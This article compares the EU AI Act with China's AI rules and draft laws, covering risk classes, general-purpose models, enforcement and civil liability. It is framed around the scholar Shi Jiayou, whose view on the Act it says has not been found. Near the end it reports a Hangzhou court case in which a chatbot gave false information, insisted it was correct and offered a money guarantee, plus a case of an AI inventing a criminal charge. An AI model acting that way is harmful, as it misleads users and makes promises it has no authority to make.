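# Shi Jiayou on the EU AI Act and its lessons for China

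## Shi Jiayou's work and the two legal systems compared

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. It covers AI in most fields, from medical devices to recruitment, and imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. China has no equivalent law, but its authorities have written separate rules for particular technologies. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China should adopt a single law and how much of the European one it should copy.

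Shi Jiayou, a scholar of civil and comparative law at Renmin University of China in Beijing, has an unusually good background for that question. But no article, interview or newspaper piece by Shi on the AI Act has surfaced in Chinese or English from any stage between the proposal of April 2021 and the Act's entry into force in 2024. One may well exist, perhaps in French. Until one is found, Shi's view of the Act, and whether it has changed, will remain unknown. The opinions that follow are those of other lawyers.

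### Shi's career and writings

Shi took a first degree in law at Renmin in 1996 and a master's in 2000, followed by a doctorate in comparative law from the University of Paris I in 2005 and another in civil and commercial law from Renmin in 2006. The University of Macau's *Curriculum Vitae* for Shi gives these dates and records that the Paris doctorate came with a publication grant. In 2006 the Paris law press LGDJ published Shi's *La codification du droit civil chinois au regard de l'expérience française*, on the codification of Chinese civil law in light of the French experience. A book in Chinese on the method of civil codification followed in 2007.

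Codifying civil law means gathering scattered rules on contracts, property, family and harm into one systematic statute. France did this in 1804. China finished only in 2020, after decades of passing separate laws on each subject. Today's debate over AI legislation raises a similar question, because lawmakers have many separate rules and must decide when, if ever, to combine them into one law.

EU law is Shi's other early subject. The Macau document lists a 2005 article on "post-modern Europe" and its implications for China, and Chinese translations of two French-language textbooks, one on the institutional law of the EU and one on its legal order, both published in Macao in 2007. A later profile, the University of Geneva's *Professor SHI Jiayou*, lists four books, some forty articles, and membership of the expert committees that the China Law Society set up in 2016 to draft new parts of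 the Civil Code on contracts and on personality rights (a person's rights over such things as name, likeness, reputation and privacy). This committee work is the item in the two profiles most closely related to AI, because Chinese courts now apply the Code's personality rights to faked faces and voices.

Shi's present rank is uncertain because both profiles, which list Shi as an associate professor, are undated. The Geneva profile, which must date from 2016 or later, also lists Shi as head of a centre on the legal systems of French-speaking countries and executive director of a national research centre for civil and commercial law. Shi may well have been promoted since then. Shi Jianzhong, who called for faster AI lawmaking in MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025), is a different scholar and a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law.

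### Rules before sale and compensation after harm

A civil lawyer approaches AI through civil liability, the duty to compensate a person one has harmed, which that person enforces in court. The AI Act mostly sets rules that public authorities enforce. If a hospital buys software for spotting tumours on scans, the provider is the company that developed the software, or had it developed, and sells it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the software in its professional work. Someone who uses an AI system purely in private life is neither. The provider of the tumour software must meet set requirements before putting it on the market, and an authority can act on a breach even if no patient has been harmed.

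Civil liability comes into play only after the software misses a tumour and the patient sues. The patient must then prove that they were harmed, that the software caused the harm and, ordinarily, that the company or the hospital was at fault.

Lawmakers who set requirements in advance must guess which uses will turn out to be dangerous, and careful and careless providers alike bear the cost of complying. Courts that award compensation don't have to make this guess, but they depend on a victim with the money and evidence to sue. Evidence is hard to get when even the developer cannot fully explain why a system gave the answer it did.

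*The Legal Regulation of AI Risk*, a Chinese article that takes the AI Act as its example, firmly favors the second method, at least for business. It attributes the Act's troubles to an attempt to regulate all AI risk in one uniform way, and proposes that China instead regulate by setting, targeting whoever applies the AI or the product that contains it. The state would regulate AI systems and their providers as such only for national security and major public safety, and leave the rest to self-regulation. Public authorities that use AI would come under a separate regime. For commercial AI, the main tool would be tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for harm.

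That plan needs courts that victims can use, and the recent Chinese record is mixed. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in *Using the Courts to Fasten AI's Seat Belt* (2026) that AI disputes had risen sharply while judges lacked clear rules for deciding them, so victims often struggled to assert their rights or hold anyone responsible. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 to close that gap. Until then, victims often could not get the compensation that the law allowed in principle.

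### How the AI Act became law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, with close attention to the new chatbots.

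Negotiators for the three institutions reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, the date on the trilogue photograph in GZERO Media's *The EU gets into the "Act" on AI*. The agreement had no legal force. Lawyers still had to finish the wording, and Parliament and the Council had to vote on it, which they did on 13 March and 21 May 2024 respectively. The EU published the final text, dated 13 June 2024, in its Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Lin Chin-fu (2025), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, counts it from that date as the world's first comprehensive AI statute. Most of its duties were to apply later, in stages.

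The Act's text changed during its long passage into law, so the date of any Chinese commentary on it matters. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which developers build into many systems. Negotiators added those rules later. *Observations on the EU AI Bill*, which Li Sheng and Gao Chaoxing (2023) wrote for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun in May 2023, describes a bill on which Parliament had not yet voted. A judgement on the Act from 2021 or 2022 may concern provisions that the final law no longer contains, or miss the ones that people now argue about most.

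Li and Gao's note also illustrates the difference in pace. China's internet regulator released draft measures on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, for public comment in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The EU's law took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, though its scope is far wider.

Chinese lawyers turned to the Act quickly once its text was final. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin like Shi, produced a full Chinese translation of the EU's AI Act (2024), which was online by early August. The German labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler first published *The EU AI Act: Background, Main Content and Assessment* (2024) in a Chinese journal. He was concerned that the requirements could burden very small firms too heavily and that vague provisions could make the law hard to carry out.

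### Where Chinese legislation stands

China's separate rules on AI predate the generative AI measures. Fang's account begins in 2017, when the State Council, China's central government, issued an AI development plan that called for accompanying laws, ethical norms and policies. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and addressed algorithmic discrimination, including charging loyal customers more than new ones. Next came rules on "deep synthesis", which cover faked or machine-made images, audio and video. The generative AI measures followed, and they require providers to respect intellectual property and personal information. All of these rules build on broader statutes, including the Personal Information Protection Law, the Data Security Law and the personality rights part of the Civil Code.

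The Supreme People's Court relied on that last part in its guidance of September 2026. By Fang's account, anyone who uses another person's face or voice without consent to make a recognisable virtual figure, and then uses or publishes it, in principle infringes that person's personality rights. Because fakes spread faster than courts can try a case, the victim can ask a court to order a platform to delete or block the material even before a lawsuit begins. The guidance bases liability on fault and divides it according to each party's degree of fault and technical control. Fang notes that it leaves open what standard a judge should use to find fault, which is an awkward omission in a system based on fault. It also leaves open, according to Fang, whether copyright protects what an AI system produces and whether training a model on other people's works infringes their rights.

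Academics had meanwhile begun to draft the missing general law. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, finished a first model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second version was out by 2024. That year a rival group, whose members included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, circulated its own draft, translated as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. None of these drafts has legal force.

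The two groups' drafts differ in emphasis. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practising lawyers, the Academy's model law provides for a dedicated AI regulator, different duties for foundation models (large models on which developers build other systems) and licences for high-risk activities. Licensing controls an activity before it begins, and is in one respect stricter than the European approach, in which many providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Zhang and Yang's group also grades AI by risk, but its draft sets out in some detail when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. In most cases it would let developers train models on copyrighted material, a question the Supreme People's Court still left open two years later.

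The editors of a Beihang University journal, introducing a forum of eight scholars titled *The Artificial Intelligence Law* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), wrote that support for AI legislation was becoming the mainstream academic view, while its aims, structure and rules remained in dispute. Yang and Zhang had just helped to write one of these drafts, so the forum was not a neutral sample. But other academics reached similar views by studying the EU's approach. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *Will the EU's AI Governance Produce a "Brussels Effect"?*, doubted that the EU could export its AI rules through the pull of its market, as it had with data protection, but still wanted China to have both a general law and special ones. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *AI Legislation*, proposed general provisions for all AI followed by specific ones for particular uses.

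The government moved towards a general AI law in 2026, but worded its plans cautiously. On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, both published their legislative plans for the year. Legal Daily's *Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development in a Prominent Place* (2026) quotes both. The State Council wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, along with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The Standing Committee was less definite. It wanted the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, and would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. It set no date, and the passage quoted does not mention a comprehensive law.

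On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to IT Home's *NDRC: Legislative Process for the AI Law to Accelerate* (2026). Yet there was still no official draft as of the summer 2026 version of Legal 500's guide, and none appears to have come out since. The headline of Xinhua's report on the Standing Committee session of 2 November (2026) mentioned bills on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors and on water management. The same day, in *AI Legislation Should Advance in the Digital Age* (2026), Beijing News reporter Chen Lu quoted a Justice Ministry official who was still urging progress on AI legislation.

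Meanwhile, new rules for specific sectors have continued to appear. In August the Standing Committee received a revision of the road traffic safety law that would set safety rules for self-driving cars (Zhang Cong, *Standing Committee Reviews Several Draft Laws and Reports*, 2026). Local legislatures are also writing AI regulations, which Outlook magazine's *Local AI Legislation Scouts the Way* (2026) describes as trials for later national rules.

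Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends making separate rules first and a unified law when the time is right. Zhi gave Legal Daily three reasons. Small rules made quickly have worked on the problems they were written for. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that a single law for all of them risks offering only empty principles. Court cases and local experiments also provide the experience needed to write a good national law. Zhi says the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology's development, its uses in industry and existing regulation.

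Those conditions have no threshold, so they could justify waiting indefinitely. Zhi also concedes a weakness in the present arrangement. The duties to file algorithms with the regulator, to be transparent and to undergo security assessments are set largely by ministry rules, which rank below statutes and can carry only limited penalties of their own. Zhi would like them raised to a higher legal level in time. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, emphasized instead that a law should name the values that everyone in the industry must attend to and settle who decides what, by which procedure. A statute of that kind could be fairly short, and lawmakers could pass it without first understanding every use of AI.

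## Risk classes, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act bases a company's duties mainly on what its system is for. Software that reads hospital scans carries many duties, while similar software that sorts holiday photographs carries almost none. The company's location matters much less, because the Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, as well as providers that sell only elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. Chinese exporters therefore have to learn the Act's classification whatever China decides about its own law. *Compliance and Risk Prevention under the EU AI Act* (2026), from East China University of Political Science and Law, is a guide written for them.

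### How the Act sorts AI systems

Article 1, in Ding's translation, lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models. One product can fall under several of these headings at once, so the four levels of risk that commentators usually describe (prohibited, high, limited and minimal) are a useful but slightly inaccurate summary.

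Article 5 contains the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. The text of 2024 has eight, and they cover AI that

- manipulates or deceives people into behaviour that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm;
- does the same by exploiting age, disability or social and economic hardship;
- scores people on their social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantage in an unrelated part of life;
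- predicts from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime;
- collects face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- uses biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifies people in public places remotely and in real time for law enforcement.

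The last ban has exceptions that let police use such systems to look for abduction victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Most of the other bans also have qualifiers, such as "significant harm" or "alone", so a lawyer can rarely tell from a technology's name whether it is banned.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is based on Annex I, which lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that detects tumours normally meets both conditions.

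The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The Commission can on its own add a use that falls within one of these areas and is at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

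Some systems on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk. A provider can claim this exception if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human's judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. The provider decides this itself, and under the 2024 text must document the decision and register the system. No exception applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability.

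The transparency duties in Article 50 depend on how a system affects the people exposed to it. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and, where the law still allows emotion recognition, tell people when it is used on them. If a system is also high-risk, these duties apply in addition to the high-risk ones.

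Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, has no special requirements, though data protection and consumer law still apply. The Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for these systems.

### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. The provider must

- run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, covering its intended purpose and the misuse one can reasonably foresee (Article 9);
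- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before the system goes on sale (Article 11);
- build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12);
- give deployers instructions that explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail (Article 13);
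- design it so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it (Article 14);
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For products under Annex I, the outside body that already checks the product also checks the AI. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs an outside body unless it has fully applied official European standards. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

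Words such as "suitable" and "sufficiently" are imprecise, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Standardization Paradigm in the EU's AI Act and Its Enlightenment for China*, describe the Act's references to standards as an open "interface" through which standards enter the law, and want China to learn from this approach. It lets engineers update the detail without a new statute, but providers have little to go on until the standards exist.

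Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, ensure that any data they input suit the system's purpose, and keep the logs for at least six months. If they see a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

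### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Shenzhen has built software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a private employer in Lyon wants to buy it.

The company starts with Article 5. Ranking CVs is legal, but if the software also rated applicants' emotions in video interviews, it would fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work, which covers recruitment according to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025. Däubler, writing on the Act's effect on labour law, also said that the Act might prohibit emotion analysis of employees.

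Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. If a company's software ranks applicants by using personal data to judge how well each would do the job, it is profiling them. The exceptions then do not apply, and the system is high-risk even if the ranking only prepares for a human recruiter's final choice.

The company must check its training data for bias. If it trained the software on ten years of hiring decisions in an industry that mostly hired men, the software may have learned to mark down a CV that mentions a women's football team. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file would not fix this. The company must correct such effects where it can, test the result against measures fixed in advance, and tell the employer for which jobs and groups of people the rankings are less accurate. The software must also let the recruiter open a low-ranked application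 and overrule the score.

Employment is one of the areas where providers check their own compliance, so no outside body examines any of this before the sale. The company signs its declaration, appoints a representative in the EU, registers the software and adds the CE mark.

The employer in Lyon must tell its workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using the software, and must tell applicants that it is using the software on them. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. A town hall buying the same product would also have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment.

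Human oversight is probably the weakest of the seven requirements. A recruiter with 3,000 applications can open number 2,900 but will rarely do so, and the law can't do much about that. Däubler's worry about small firms also has some basis, because a start-up with five employees must meet the same requirements as a multinational, although the Act allows it simpler paperwork.

### The postponement of 2026

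None of these duties applies to the Shenzhen company yet. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the new dates in November 2025 as the latest possible ones, with an earlier start if standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

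The high-risk duties were delayed mainly because the European standards bodies were late. Without standards, companies would have had to prove that their data were "sufficiently representative" with no agreed way to measure this. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Because companies have sixteen more months to sell applicant-ranking software before the duties begin, more of it will never have to meet the requirements.

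### Why general-purpose models needed rules of their own

The employer in Lyon might instead skip the specialist product, paste the CVs into an ordinary chatbot that was not built for hiring, and ask for the ten best. Under Article 25, an employer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use like this becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. But this employer has never seen the training data and cannot check it for bias.

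The 2021 proposal did not handle this well because it classified systems by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. In *The European Union AI Act*, Bertin Martens (2024), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described the Act as essentially a product-safety law. Such a law is hard to apply to large language models because people can adapt them to almost unlimited uses, so nobody can assess every risk or write a rule for each use. Martens saw the general duty not to harm fundamental rights as an attempt to get round this problem.

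In the negotiations, the Council wanted to extend adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted separate duties for the underlying models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Wang Zijian (2025), in *A Study of Regulatory Decisions on General-Purpose AI*, argues that small European firms influenced the outcome more than the big multinationals did because they shared the EU's wish for technological sovereignty. This is an undergraduate thesis, so its explanation is best treated as a hypothesis.

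The final text places duties on the model's provider whatever the later use. Under Article 53 the provider must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

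Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to do so.

"Systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them. Those abilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs in the systemic-risk class.

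A common estimate of training computation for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24,

which is below the line. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and put it above.

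The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

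The threshold is easy to apply, and a developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will exceed it. But as training methods improve, a later model can match an older one with far less computation and stay under the threshold, while a large but mediocre model exceeds it. The Commission may change the threshold for this reason.

### The Chinese debate over risk classes

Chinese scholars mostly accept that dangerous uses need stricter rules than harmless ones. In *Comparing the AI Governance Models of the EU and the US* (2024), Shen Peng, Gong Jin and Gong Chen recommended a graded system for China because it would allow finer regulation. The scholars' draft by Zhang and Yang also grades AI by risk. Scholars disagree about whether to fix the grades in a statute.

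*The Legal Regulation of AI Risk* contains the sharpest criticism. It accepts that the EU's classification makes some sense but finds the levels unscientific and rigid, and sees a tension in putting product risks and risks to fundamental rights into one scheme. For example, Articles 9 to 15 apply to both lifts and the job software, yet an engineer can count how often a lift's brakes fail, while there is no equally settled test of whether the software ranked an applicant fairly.

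The criticism that the classification is rigid goes too far when applied to the whole scheme, because Annex III is a list of settings and the Commission can extend it. The criticism fits better where the Act is fixed, in the closed list of eight areas and the single set of requirements for all of them. Under those requirements, a bakery that buys software to sort thirty job applications has the same basic duties as a bank that sorts thirty thousand.

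Xu and Zhang also complain of rigid regulation, but they are criticizing China's existing rules. They want China to draw on the EU's experience while adjusting its rules to each setting, so that control is neither excessive nor too weak. They also propose a clear safety floor, partly to stop officials from treating everything as a security matter and holding back industry. This floor would work much like the bans in Article 5, so their proposal is closer to the European law than the phrase "rules for each setting" suggests. Unlike a fixed list, however, it leaves companies unsure what the rules will be after the next adjustment.

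Others would rather not write a comprehensive scheme yet. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) argues for "moving fast in small steps" because the wider effects of a new technology may become visible only after ten years or so. Legal 500 similarly describes China's existing practice as a "small-incision" approach of targeted rules.

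The best recent example is China's small step on AI companions, which addresses a harm that the European list largely missed. On 10 April 2026, China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued measures for services that offer sustained emotional interaction by imitating humans. The measures treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, as a University of Cologne blog post explains. Under the AI Act, a companion chatbot would mainly have to disclose that it is a machine, unless it manipulated users badly enough to fall under Article 5.

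Regulating in small steps works less well for hiring software. The nearest Chinese rule is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them and refuse one made by machine alone. The law also requires an impact assessment beforehand. But these duties fall on whoever handles the personal data, typically the employer, and the company that trained the software may be the only one able to find the bias. Small steps work well when a problem is conspicuous enough to get its own rule, but bias in hiring software is hard to notice because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

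Supporters of legislating in small steps can cite the European postponement, but it is only moderate evidence for their approach. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models started on schedule. A shortage of technical standards delayed the rest, and a narrow Chinese rule on hiring or medical software would need such standards too.

*China's AI Legislation* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to lists of risks altogether. It traces many of the dangers to a mismatch between a system's power to act and its intelligence, and argues that the law should match both to the task. This might explain why the same model is safe for drafting letters but unsafe for running a power station. But a regulator would still have to decide which tasks need which safeguards, and would probably need a list to do so.

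Su and Shen's doubts about the EU's influence suggest that China would not isolate itself by going its own way. They argue that countries already agree on the broad principles of AI governance, while their regulators compete, each backed by its own industry. Shen went further in *The Two-Way Interaction of International and Domestic AI Law* (2025), written with Chen Xu'anli, arguing that China's quick, setting-by-setting rules could influence law abroad. Coringrato (2025), in *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, found that some of the EU's risk tiers remain largely confined to the EU, while the idea of matching rules to risk is spreading unevenly.

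Chinese judges already take the European risk categories as a reference when they decide who should pay for harm, according to Wei Lin (2025) in *Rapport chinois*, a report for a legal conference in South Korea. China has not legislated on risk levels, and the EU did not write its classes to settle compensation. Lin also puts self-driving cars in the high-risk group, whereas the AI Act leaves them mostly to separate EU vehicle law. Lin thinks China could introduce graded duties similar to the EU's in the long run.

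## Enforcement and compensation for harm

Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise AI systems, such as the applicant-ranking software from Shenzhen. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, a department it set up in 2024.

### Who enforces the Act

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of body that already removes unsafe toys from sale. Where a product safety law applies, the authority for that product normally checks the AI as well, so the medical devices regulator would check tumour-detection software. An authority can demand documents and training data, and it can demand the source code if these don't show whether a high-risk system complies. It can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from sale. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into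 account but doesn't have to open a case.

The AI Office can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model. If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model.

Articles 99 and 101, in Ding's translation, set these maximum fines:

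| Breach | Maximum fine | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned form of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities or courts |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | National authorities or courts |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities or courts |
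| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, but for small firms Article 99 sets it at the lower one. A group with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000.

Member states have been able to impose fines for banned practices since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to test models, restrict them and fine their providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. A case of this kind would normally need more than the four months since then to reach a fine. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements cannot begin until those requirements, which were postponed, apply.

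### How Chinese regulators enforce their rules

China carries out more of its checks before launch, through security assessments and algorithm filings with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Content and labelling rules also apply. Wei Lin, who describes these arrangements in *Rapport chinois*, calls them agile because officials can revise the requirements as the technology changes.

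Chinese regulators also act on a large scale. In June 2025 the CAC reported measures against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. But the penalties depend heavily on which law a company has broken. The generative AI measures mostly refer to the penalties in other statutes, and where those set none, regulators can warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law, by contrast, can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 under that law and two others.

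Xu and Zhang list the lack of a clearly designated supervisor as one of five weaknesses in China's present rules. They propose that central and local authorities coordinate their work and involve other bodies in it. The European arrangement only partly solves this problem. Models have one supervisor, but a company selling AI systems across the EU may still deal with several authorities in each country.

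### The missing claim for damages

None of the money from these fines goes to the person harmed. Unlike EU data protection law, the AI Act doesn't give people a right to compensation when a company breaks it. A rejected job applicant who wants damages must find another law to sue under. In *Closing the Gap*, Arenos Karsten (2025) criticized the EU's AI rules for concentrating on prevention and offering victims little or nothing after harm occurred.

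The Commission had meant to deal with this through two directives it proposed in September 2022. Directives are EU laws that member states must write into their national law.

The AI Liability Directive would have kept the rule that a victim must normally show fault, but made the evidence easier to get. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence once the victim had shown that the claim was plausible and had made a reasonable attempt to obtain it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

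The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that the victim would have had to show that the defendant had broken a legal duty, that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant disproved it. For example, if a provider had neglected to check its training data, the victim would not have had to trace how bad data produced a particular answer.

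Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability*, thought this too weak. A language model can behave unpredictably even if its developer took reasonable care, in which case there is no fault to prove, however much evidence the court orders the developer to disclose. They favored moving towards strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The member states and Parliament could not agree even on the milder text. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

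The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

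The new directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, so victims of defective products get some of the help that the withdrawn proposal would have given them. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough, so an applicant whom the Shenzhen software unfairly marks down would have to rely on equality or data protection law.

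### Fault and strict liability in China

Under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, a person who is at fault for harming another must pay compensation. The victim usually has to prove fault, but in some situations a statute presumes it and the defendant must disprove it. Strict liability applies only where a statute provides for it, as the Code does for defective products and highly dangerous activities.

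The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 keeps fault as the default basis for AI liability. Under it, judges should consider factors such as the system's autonomy and transparency, and whether the defendant could have foreseen and controlled the risk. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, stresses that the guidance is a policy document for judges and creates no new law, though it carries considerable weight in practice. The court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University made the same point to CCTV News in *AI Disputes Now Have a Yardstick* (2026), saying that a company that has done nothing wrong will not have to pay.

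Some judges who reviewed the draft were less protective of developers. One spoke of curbing developers' "profit impulse" so that they would take more responsibility for safety, according to the People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026).

The guidance treats AI built into physical objects differently from generative AI. Sun Haoliang explains in *Translating the Rules* (2026) that a self-driving car comes under product liability because it can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly produces information. To decide whether an AI product is defective, a court should look at its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has.

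The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the fault rule in a case brought by a chatbot user. The user had asked about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that the information was correct and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise, either for itself or for the company that provides it, and found that the company was not at fault. The People's Court Daily mentions another case in which a provider was liable after its AI generated a false criminal charge against someone.

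Lin's report gives a wider view of these rules, but it dates from 2025. Lin describes the Chinese model as "extension of existing law" plus "flexible regulation". The report was the Chinese contribution to a conference of the Association Henri Capitant, a society of civil lawyers based in France. An old curriculum vitae lists Shi as chair of the association's Chinese section, but Lin, of Zhongnan University, is the report's only named author, and the report does not mention Shi.

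Lin extends existing law rather far in suggesting that courts could treat medical AI and surgical robots as dangerous activities, with strict liability, and presume that the developer of a high-risk system was at fault. The report does not tie the presumption to a statute or a judgment. Lin also concedes that no Chinese law clearly settles liability for AI and that scholars disagree. Supporters of strict liability say that victims cannot prove fault inside an opaque system, while opponents fear that the cost would drive small firms out of the market. The 2026 guidance makes Lin's suggestion harder to defend, because the Code's specific provisions on dangerous activities cover hazards such as explosives, high voltage and high-speed rail, and software has not been added to them.

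### A missed tumour

In a hypothetical case, a patient's scan shows a small, treatable tumour, but the hospital's software marks the scan as clear and a radiologist agrees. Eight months later, another doctor finds the cancer, which has by then spread. The software was sold as a medical device, and in the European version of the case it was sold after 9 December 2026.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Help with proof |
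|---|---|---|
| EU: against the manufacturer | Defect, injury and the link between them | Disclosure and several presumptions |
| EU: against the hospital | Usually fault, injury and the link | Depends on national law |
| China: against the manufacturer or hospital, for defective software | Use of the software, injury and the link | The defendant must show that the product was not defective |
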